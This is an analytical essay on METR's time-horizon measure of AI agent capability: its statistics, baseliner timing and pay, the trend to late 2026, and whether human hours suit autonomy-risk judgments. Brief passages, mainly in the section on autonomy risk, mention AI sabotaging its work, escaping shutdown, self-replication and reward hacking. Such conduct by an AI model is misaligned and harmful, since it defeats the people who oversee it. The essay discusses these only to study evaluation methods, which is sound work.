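# Whether Human Completion Time Is a Sound Unit for AI Autonomy Risk

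## What does it mean to rate an AI in human hours?

A time horizon rates an AI system's ability as a length of human working time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line and work through a task over many steps. METR predicts that an agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours will succeed half the time on test tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to guess when agents will manage projects that take people a month or more, and evaluators use time horizons when judging whether a model could do serious harm on its own.

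### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It starts with a collection of self-contained tasks, each with a clear success criterion that a program can check.

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three sources. METR wrote 66 of them as single steps from a software developer's day, each taking a person between one and thirty seconds, so that weak older models could pass some of them. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. One three-second task is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour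 tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. These people, called baseliners, are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 of these timed attempts, called baselines, totaling 2,529 hours.

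A task's human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. (This is the nth root of the n times multiplied together. One very slow person raises it less than they would raise an ordinary average.) METR leaves out failed attempts, and on the longer tasks, from HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no baselines and used researchers' estimates. People can keep improving a RE-Bench solution for as long as time allows, so METR fixed the human time for those tasks at eight hours and counted an agent as successful if it matched the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

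Next the agent tries every task several times. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task. METR now does six runs, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. Each run has a cap on time and on the amount of text the model may generate. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent gets the scoring program to record a pass without doing the work as intended. Every run counts as either a pass or a fail.

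METR now has, for each agent, a list of human times and a list of passes and fails, and it fits a curve to them. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It is easiest to write in terms of log-odds. If *p* is the probability of success, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. For a task with human time *t*:

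$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

The number *a* reflects how strong the agent is overall, and *b* is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the human time doubles. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so log₂ *t* = *a*/*b* and the 50% time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). Kwa and colleagues write the same curve in terms of the horizon, as a logistic function of the difference between the log of the horizon and the log of the task's human time.

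Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope *b* of 0.6. Measuring *t* in hours, log₂ 4 is 2, so *a* must be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. To find the 80% horizon, note that an 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural log of 4 is about 1.39. Solving 1.39 = 1.2 − 0.6 log₂ *t* gives log₂ *t* ≈ −0.31, or about 0.8 hours. The 80% horizon is 48 minutes. The rest of the curve looks like this:

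| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 12% |

So the same agent is a "four-hour" or a "48-minute" agent, depending on the reliability required. This fivefold gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.54 and 0.69. Success also falls gradually as tasks get longer, so this agent still has about a one in eight chance at a task ten times longer than its 50% horizon.

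For dangerous or costly work, one would like to know the 99% horizon, which is about 71 seconds in the example, according to the formula. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

The method borrows from item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that psychologists use to estimate the difficulty of test questions and the ability of test takers together, from who passes which questions. Kwa and colleagues kept the curve but set each task's difficulty in advance to the logarithm of its human time, instead of estimating it from the pattern of passes and fails. This is why the result is in hours. It also means the method assumes that tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI, an assumption that the fit can support or weaken.

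### What the number is not

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article which said that the original plot of time horizons against release dates was often misinterpreted. The most common mistake is probably to read the horizon as the length of time an agent can run unattended. METR explicitly rejects this reading, because the horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human. An agent that runs for a week has shown nothing about its horizon unless a person would have needed a comparable time to get the same result.

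The time an agent takes doesn't affect its horizon, so a success that takes the agent ten minutes counts the same as one that takes it two hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, and they need to look up less.

A task can involve many hours of human work without being long in METR's sense. METR considers a model that solves a thousand math problems in a row, each of which would take a person an hour. That adds up to a thousand hours of human work, but METR would call it a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people could solve the problems in parallel within an hour, and a mistake on one would not affect the others. Searching ten million words of text for a single fact is similar, since many readers can split the text between them. METR's example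 of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. A worker who could sustain a train of thought for only an hour could finish the thousand problems but would fail at the debugging. The distinction matters for risk because software that anyone can copy can easily produce a large volume of work, but agents, at least in 2025, were bad at keeping a single plan on course when something unexpected happened.

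The 50% success rate in a time horizon is an average over tasks the agent always passes, tasks it always fails, and tasks it sometimes passes. METR looked at GPT-5, an OpenAI model that then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest. The 50% figure may therefore be a poor guide to whether an agent will complete a particular task, because the real chance is quite often close to zero or one.

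Finally, the hours depend on who does the tasks and what the tasks are. The baseliners start each task without the background of someone who knows the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for a day. The tasks are also nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

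### From 2025 to the November 2026 suite

Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of rating AI by human working time to the researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed describing a general AI by the length of time over which it could outperform most knowledgeable people. Their contribution was to measure it. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, an increase of nearly twelve doublings. An exponential trend fitted the models well, with a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons grew at almost exactly the same rate. If the trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Kwa and colleagues also noted that o3 lay above the long-run trend, and that if growth had really sped up in 2024, agents could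 reach the one-month horizon in 2027 or even late 2026.

Models soon began to outgrow the tasks, so in January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and the times for the rest were estimates. With the new tasks, the horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the doubling time for the trend since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. That is reasonable, but it means that both the horizon and its growth rate depend partly on the choice of tasks.

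But within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost everything in it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how saturation makes time-horizon estimates less certain. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. Soon afterwards, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval is wide because an agent that passes nearly all the long tasks leaves few failures for estimating where its success rate falls. In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

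The successor appeared on November 20, 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the headline horizon at about a work week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Both figures come from a news outlet's account of METR's results, and "about a work week" is a round number, so neither can be compared closely with the earlier estimates. If a work week means 40 hours, though, frontier models have reached the optimistic end of Cotra's January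 range.

Press accounts of the update, including both of these, also give four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. This is a mistake, or at least a conflation, because the 2025 paper gave seven months for the whole period, and four months is close to the rate that version 1.1 later gave for models since 2023. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of a little over three with a seven-month doubling time and ten with a 3.6-month one. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the faster rate would reach the 167-hour month around mid-2027, about a year before the early end of Kwa and colleagues' main projection.

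### Why the unit caught on

Most AI tests, called benchmarks, report the percentage of questions answered correctly. That percentage means little outside its own test, and it can't rise above 100. Kwa and colleagues complained that models were reaching top scores on benchmarks faster and faster, and that no common measure could compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and the Claude models of 2025. Some test-makers had also chosen questions because current models got them wrong, which biases any comparison between models and people.

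Human time avoids much of this problem. It puts fixing a bug in a chemistry simulation and speeding up a slow trading program on the same scale, though the two tasks have little else in common. The scale has no upper limit in principle, since one can always think of a longer project. A 2019 model rated at two seconds can also appear on the same chart as a 2026 model rated at one week.

A rating in human hours also seems easy to understand. Few people outside the field could say what a score of 70% on a coding benchmark implies, but anyone who has held a job has a sense of what can be done in an afternoon and what takes a week. Cotra calls measuring in human time the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. This helps when the audience includes ministers and company boards, but it also leads to misreadings, because people interpret the number using what they know about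 what a colleague could do in the same time.

### What autonomy risk asks of a unit

Autonomy risk is the risk of serious harm from AI systems that act with little human direction. An AI might sabotage its assigned work, spread to computers where nobody can shut it down, or speed up AI development beyond people's ability to make it safe. Kwa and colleagues open their paper with such dangers, including AI that develops chemical, biological or nuclear weapons by itself and AI that copies itself and adapts outside human control. They add that many leading developers have committed to measuring specific capabilities to decide on safeguards. METR cannot test every new model, so it tends to prioritize evaluations that will be used to assess autonomy-related risks.

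Building a weapon or escaping control would presumably take a person many hours of connected work. An agent that fails at tasks that take a person more than ten minutes therefore looks unlikely to do either, while one that can complete a month-long project looks much less safe. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out that an agent with a one-month horizon, even at 50% reliability, could do catastrophic harm. This argument works only if human hours meet four requirements.

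1. The hours have to be repeatable. If METR hired a second group of baseliners and timed them on the same tasks, each model's horizon should come out about the same. People differ a good deal in speed, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the spread between them would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though doubling times hardly change.

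2. Human time has to predict which tasks an AI will pass. Averaged over the models in the 2025 paper it did this well, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. Individual tasks of the same length still varied widely in difficulty for models. The prediction also has to hold for work unlike the test tasks, and there is some reason to doubt it: when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports.

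3. Equal multiples of human time have to mark equal gains in ability. The straight line in the formula assumes this, and so does anyone who treats each doubling as one more step of the same size. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed the assumption and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

4. The scale has to track danger. An agent with a longer horizon should be able to do more harm if left to itself, and a short horizon should be grounds for some reassurance. The formula cannot settle this, since nothing in it refers to harm. A task gets its place on the scale from how long it keeps a person busy, and someone with the right password can delete a company's backups in under a minute.

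## How much does a task's length depend on which humans are timed?

A task's length depends a great deal on who is timed. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and when it compared a few of them with people who maintained the code, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. Choices about how to average the attempts and how to treat failed ones can change time horizons by a further quarter to a half. The doubling time is much steadier because it stays the same if every task's length is wrong by the same factor. It would still be distorted by an error that varies with task length, which METR would struggle to detect among long tasks because it has so few measured times for them.

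### The people and their pay

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the AI news site Transformer, Nathan Witkin pieces together from METR's papers how METR got its human baseline times. For HCAST, the source of most tasks longer than a minute, 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues add that METR timed its own employees on the single-step tasks, with three or four people per task. It used a special web app because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is too much when some tasks take under two seconds.

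Witkin thinks this sample is far too small and narrow to support claims about how long tasks take "humans". The 2025 paper had 286 successful attempts for 97 HCAST tasks, or about three each, and the same person often did several tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, tasks in version 1.1 typically had about four attempts each, including failures.

METR would not need a representative sample of engineers if it only wanted a consistent scale, but with three people timed per task, that scale is imprecise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, which is roughly the average if many more such people tried it. If the errors are independent, averaging three attempts narrows this to a factor of about 1.8. A task rated at four hours could then easily have been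 rated at two and a half or six with three different people.

Witkin also objects to how METR paid its baseliners, which was $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person also got their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Witkin argues that most baseliners did better by going slowly, because slower work meant more paid hours and only one person could win the speed bonus. That would inflate the human times.

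It is unclear whether people would earn more by dawdling. On a task that takes four hours at $80 an hour, an extra hour of dawdling earns $80. The speed bonus is $320, but with three people on the task, the average chance of winning it is one in three, so it is worth about $107 on average. If other tasks are waiting, dawdling also delays the hourly pay and possible bonuses from those. Kwa and colleagues thought the scheme instead encouraged people to guess or give up early so that they could move on to tasks with better expected earnings. Timing the same tasks under a different pay scheme would show which effect is larger.

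### Newcomers and maintainers

An appendix to the 2025 paper compares maintainers with outside baseliners. METR had both groups work on five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from one of its own code repositories, and got both times for four jobs. Three took a maintainer five minutes each and baseliners 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a baseliner 113, and the baseliner's solution still needed changes before it could be used.

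Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI models from 2024 on the issues. The models succeeded about as often as the baseliners' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A maintainer took under five minutes to write simple comments in ten files, but the models failed at this job in all of about 30 runs. The baseliners and the models seem to have struggled for different reasons, though. Baseliners often didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

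This sample is tiny, but it is the main evidence for reading METR's hours as those of a low-context worker, meaning a skilled person new to the project. The test can't show whether the same gap holds for longer work, but if it did, an agent with an eight-hour horizon could do only what takes a maintainer between 30 and 90 minutes.

Witkin argues that the experienced engineer is the right comparison, since employers mostly give people work they already know how to do. If an agent completes a task that takes a baseliner five hours but would take a suitable engineer only one, the five-hour figure exaggerates how much labor the agent can replace. METR agrees that its times likely overestimate how long an expert takes, but it still uses people with little context because the agent starts without context too. That seems reasonable, though METR's results page defines the horizon in terms of a "human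 expert", which makes it easy to mistake the times for those of an experienced engineer.

For autonomy risk, which humans an AI should be compared with probably depends on the danger. An AI breaking into an unfamiliar network is in a newcomer's position, but one sabotaging a project it has worked on for weeks may know the code as well as any maintainer.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a different set of machine-learning tasks and uses a different reference person, a median AI researcher working without AI help. A language model estimated that person's times. METR let people use AI tools on the RE-Bench research problems, which would tend to make them faster. *WeirdML Time Horizons* warns that such differences could shift the absolute horizons, so a model with a four-hour horizon on one scale may not have a four-hour horizon on the other.

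Even newcomers spend some of the measured time on things other than solving the problem. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. A nine-minute task may therefore include only two to seven minutes of what most people would call the task.

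### Turning several attempts into one number

Suppose three baseliners finish a task in one, two and eight hours, and a fourth gives up after ten. The length of the task depends on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | Task length |
| --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's rule) | 2.5 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 3.7 hours |
| Geometric mean, with the failure counted as a ten-hour success | 3.6 hours |

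METR prefers the geometric mean because human times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicts the models' success better than the arithmetic mean does. In a later METR note on the method's limits, Kwa says the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%. The difference is larger in the example because one person took eight times as long as another.

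Dropping the failure has a similar effect. The person who gave up after ten hours showed that the task would have taken them more than ten. Survival analysis can use times known only to exceed some value, and medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The table's third row is a crude version of this, and its estimate is probably still too low because it assumes that the fourth person was just about to finish.

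Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts for two reasons. Estimating how the chance of success rises with time spent would have taken many more attempts per task. Many failures also seemed to have little to do with how hard the task would be for an AI. People lacked the right expertise, or gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

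abstractapplic (2025), in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, raises the same concern, having written one of the tasks. Baseliners could drop a task when they were getting nowhere, and METR in effect cut most of them off at eight hours. If only the people who finish within eight hours count, a task that takes most people twelve will look like a task of less than eight. This bias runs opposite to the one Witkin worries about, since it makes the human times too short and the AI's horizon too short with them.

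In the reanalysis of November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

### When nobody has finished the task

In the 2025 paper, METR relied on estimates of human completion time for about one task in eight. Nguyen and Fithian report that the share was 29% in version 1.1, because METR had no measured times or too few successes for those tasks. These gaps are concentrated in tasks of eight hours or more, where METR had timed people on only five of 31.

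A METR researcher estimating a task's length may consult an expert, look at similar tasks that people have completed, or use the time someone spent checking that the task works. abstractapplic, whose task no baseliner ever completed, says that METR's main evidence for its length was the number of hours reported by a playtester whom abstractapplic had recruited and managed. Both of them earned more if that number was higher. abstractapplic was honest and trusts that the playtester was too, but finds the incentive disquieting. This is only one task, but METR had no successful baseline to check the reported time against.

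METR has checked its estimates of task length against the times of people who later did the tasks. About 80% of the estimates came within a factor of four of the measured length. This makes them slightly less accurate than a single timed attempt and much less accurate than the average of three.

Random errors of this size bias the top of the scale upward, because the tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately those rated too high, just as the top scorers on an exam were on average somewhat lucky. An agent that passes a "20-hour" task may have passed a 12-hour one. *Impact of modelling assumptions* estimates the effect by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons change, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggests that removing the noise would lower the 50% horizons of the best models at the time by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere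 from zero to 60%. A simpler check, treating every task rated above eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

So counting failures would raise the horizons of leading models by about a third, and correcting for noise would lower them by roughly as much. The two figures come from separate analyses and the second is very uncertain, so the fact that they roughly cancel out offers little reassurance.

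### Why the doubling time is steadier

Suppose the measured horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *D* months, so that after *m* months it is *H* × 2^(*m*/*D*). If METR's times are all wrong by the same factor *c*, perhaps because it hired slow people, the corrected horizon is *cH* × 2^(*m*/*D*), which is higher or lower at every date but still doubles every *D* months.

The result is different if the error depends on length. Suppose true time is proportional to measured time raised to a power *k*. The corrected horizon is then proportional to 2^(*km*/*D*), and it doubles every *D*/*k* months. With *k* = 0.8, a four-month doubling time becomes 4/0.8 = 5 months. The table shows both cases for a horizon that starts at one hour:

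| Month | Measured horizon | If every task really takes half as long | If true time is measured time to the power 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1.7 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 5.3 hours |

Forecasts are much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues give an example using OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, AI would get there 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would get there 4.8 years later.

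ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the idea that the growth rate is fairly robust to errors in the human times. METR calculates its confidence intervals as if each task's human time were exactly known, which Witkin had criticized. ErnestScribbler let the times vary to reflect the small number of attempts, the failures, and the tasks that nobody completed. The confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even when a shared error in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the recent doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress.

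Witkin responds to this kind of argument by saying that the baselines are wrong in different ways. Experts might save the most time on long tasks, because even an expert can't do a very short task much faster. If so, timing people with more of the relevant expertise would reduce the measured lengths of long tasks the most, and the doubling time would be longer than METR reports. This is the case where *k* is below one.

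The limited evidence points the other way, at least for fairly short tasks. In METR's repository, maintainers were 14 to 18 times faster on the five-minute tasks but only about five and a half times faster on the 20-minute one. METR saw a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes. Its creators had asked people to guess how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' knowledge of the code. METR's analysis counted fixes rated at under 15 minutes as taking about four minutes, but the four that baseliners tried took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, about as expected.

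This error probably had a large effect on the trend. For models from 2024, the doubling time was around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's own tasks. Weak models mostly pass easy tasks, and the guesses made easy tasks look too short, so the weak models' horizons were too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of less than a minute on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's horizon was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, so the guesses may not explain the whole gap. But if familiarity with the code does save proportionally more time on short tasks, measuring in maintainers' hours would make progress look faster, the opposite of what Witkin predicts. None of these tasks took anyone much more than three hours, so we can't tell from them whether the same holds for forty-hour tasks.

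ErnestScribbler raises another possible bias, which can't be tested with the public data. METR may have given the harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, which would make long tasks look too short. Correcting for this would shorten the doubling time. Correcting for the omission of failures would also shorten it, since failures are more common on long tasks, while correcting for overestimates among the longest tasks would lengthen it.

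In reply to worries about errors that vary with task length, Kwa argues that such an error would have to be very large to matter, because METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. This is persuasive for the long-run trend. To get *k* = 0.8 over that whole range, the error at one end would have to differ from the error at the other by a factor of 10,000^0.2, or about six.

But forecasters now care mostly about the recent trend, which covers a much narrower range of task lengths. From one hour to 40 hours, a relative error of about a factor of two (40^0.2) between the two ends of that range is enough to produce *k* = 0.8. A shared error that large is quite plausible because most of the long tasks have estimated times, and individual estimates are often off by more. Kwa credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, with a version of this point, that if METR has systematically misjudged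 its long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

Witkin goes further, and too far, in a reply to readers at Transformer, saying that METR's graph should not change anyone's mind beyond persuading them that AI is getting better at software engineering. Measured horizons have grown from two seconds to about a work week, a factor of roughly 70,000, while even the largest gap between maintainers and baseliners is a factor of 18. Witkin is more justified in doubting the hours themselves, which could easily be off by a factor of two even for the kind of worker METR has in mind.

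### The baseliners' own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also fitted METR's curve to the human baseliners and found that they had a 50% time horizon of about 90 minutes. By this measure, o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals in April 2025.

Kwa and colleagues think the 1.5-hour human horizon is artificially low. METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, so one would expect their horizon to be about eight hours, but many of the failures came from the incentive to give up and move on. This explanation is plausible. But if the failures are weak evidence of what people can do, comparing the success rates of people and agents is weak evidence of which is better. METR's task lengths measure how long the task took those who finished it, and a large share of the professionals who tried the longer tasks didn't finish.

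*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human failures instead of discarding them. It plots success curves for the AI and the baseliners, and defines the AI's horizon as the task length where they cross. The AI is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than this. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The method is appealing because it compares AI with what people achieve, rather than with a fixed 50% success rate that employers and regulators have no particular reason to choose.

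A task's measured length is extremely sensitive to which humans are timed. When the human and AI performance curves have nearly the same slope, a small shift in one can greatly change where they cross, and so change the AI's time horizon. The title of a related post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives a figure of more than 800,000 years. In the comments, its author reports that if properly motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on this measure would be 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which AI matches people moves much less, from early to late 2026. A horizon that can fall from more than 800,000 years to about half an hour because of one assumption about effort is not usable for judging risk without better baselines.

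### The longest tasks in the newest suite

This matters more for the suite that METR introduced in November 2026, because its tasks are longer. Newsroom America describes the human times for these tasks as estimates but doesn't explain who made them or how. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix whose title, "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining", suggests that some times were estimated and others measured.

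Cost alone would give METR a reason to estimate how long the longest tasks take instead of timing people on them. At the HCAST rates, three successful attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000 in hourly pay, before bonuses and pay for people who fail. Each baseliner would also need a free week, and METR would have to drop its earlier eight-hour limit. The headline horizon of about a work week therefore probably depends largely on expert judgment of how long the hardest tasks would take. If those judgments are no better than METR's earlier ones, a task rated at 40 hours has about a one in five chance of taking less than ten hours or more than 160.

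## Which tasks are slow for people and easy for models, and which are the reverse?

Among tasks that take people equally long, AI models tend to do better on those where people spend most of the time typing, reading or looking things up. They tend to do worse on those that require good eyesight, steady hands or knowledge of the setting, which people mostly have without trying. On METR's software tasks, human completion time predicts models' success well over the full range from seconds to hours. It is a much weaker predictor among tasks of similar length, and in some work outside software it predicts almost nothing.

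### The fit on METR's software tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that human time accounts for about four fifths of the variation in success rates (an R² of 0.80 to 0.83), which is a correlation of roughly −0.9. Much of this strength comes from the huge range of task lengths, from one second to 16 hours. Picking out a shell script is obviously easier than writing custom code for a graphics chip, and comparisons like that raise the correlation. For a rough estimate of the range's effect, suppose the tasks are spread evenly across it on a logarithmic scale, and that AI difficulty (how hard a task is for AI systems, judging by which of them solve it) differs from what human time predicts by the same typical factor at every length. An R² of 0.8 then implies a typical factor of about five. With that much scatter, R² among tasks of one to 16 hours would be only about 0.2. Current models differ from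 one another mainly on tasks of that length or longer.

The single-step tasks that take under a minute are also a different type of test from the longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the two groups. Part of the correlation between human completion time and model success probably reflects this difference in type.

METR's results for GPT-5 show the scatter more directly. If human time determined how hard a task was, GPT-5 would have had close to a 50% chance of passing each attempt at a task near its horizon. All six attempts would then have had the same result on about 3% of these tasks. In fact, GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third of them and failed every attempt on about another third, so something other than length decided most of the outcomes.

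Different models largely succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between pairs of models in which tasks they could complete. Some of this correlation arises because every model does better on short tasks. But they also point out that an unusually easy sample of tasks would raise every model's horizon together, which is why they trust the trend more than any single horizon.

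One can estimate how difficult a task is for AIs directly from their passes and failures, then compare that difficulty with human completion time. Fithian's reanalysis does this for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty for AIs rises with human time over most of the range, but is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes.

### Why the two orderings differ

Some of the time people spend on a task has little to do with what makes it hard for a model. People type slowly, read documentation for unfamiliar tools and look up half-forgotten commands, while agents skip most of this. Two tasks may each take a person two hours, one because it involves an obscure file format and the other because it needs a clever idea. The first will probably be much easier for a model whose training data covered the format.

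Reading is an extreme example of a task that is slow for people and easy for models. The research group Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that AI systems could already quickly retrieve information from texts that would take most people days to read. METR wouldn't count this as a long task, but the tasks it does count as long often include a lot of reading, which a model finishes in moments.

Tasks that depend on perception and movement are often quick for people but hard for models. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa put the real-world coffee-making horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model, at only about two minutes. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5, from the same company, had a horizon of nearly five hours on software tasks. Making coffee feels trivial to people because they have had decades of practice at seeing and handling objects before anyone times them. The two-minute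 figure describes one model at one date and will have become outdated quickly, but a gap of more than a hundredfold between two kinds of task is hard to attribute to measurement error.

Operating a computer by sight, with a mouse and keyboard, is also easier for people than for models. OSWorld tests this skill on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI reports that people completed about 73% of its tasks, in a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best systems in 2025 completed a little over 40%. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of them. The agents had often written a correct and detailed plan but then clicked in the wrong place.

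People also know things about their situation that nobody has written down. Epoch AI gives the example of email. Most emails take much less than an hour to write, and models can write fluent ones faster than anyone can type. But to answer a message about a possible job, the writer has to know whether they want it, when they are free and perhaps what was said over lunch last month. The few minutes a person takes to write the reply don't include the months it took to learn all this. A model starts without that knowledge, so it may fail at a five-minute email even if it can complete a five-hour programming task.

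Training further widens the mismatch between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for models. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In METR's latest tests, models still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that presumably takes a person far less time than a week of programming.

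How easily a program can check a task isn't obviously related to how long the task takes a person. METR's scale depends on automatic scoring, so most of its tasks are the kind that training favors. Kwa acknowledges in the January note that any task a program can grade can also become a training exercise. To write test tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities, METR would have to make them more realistic than the exercises AI companies use, which is hard. Kwa adds that METR, like most test-makers, mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. That choice could favor tasks that are about to become easy for models.

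Which tasks are hard for models also changes as models improve. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 only twice. o1 gave up too early 16 times, compared with eight for GPT-4, though the tasks it failed were harder. Tasks that need patient trial and error were therefore especially hard for GPT-4 and less so for o1, although the time they take people stayed the same.

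### Length and difficulty in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, most of them outside the areas METR usually tests. Lead author Kwa and a colleague ran almost no new tests. They combined published AI scores with whatever human completion times they could find or estimate.

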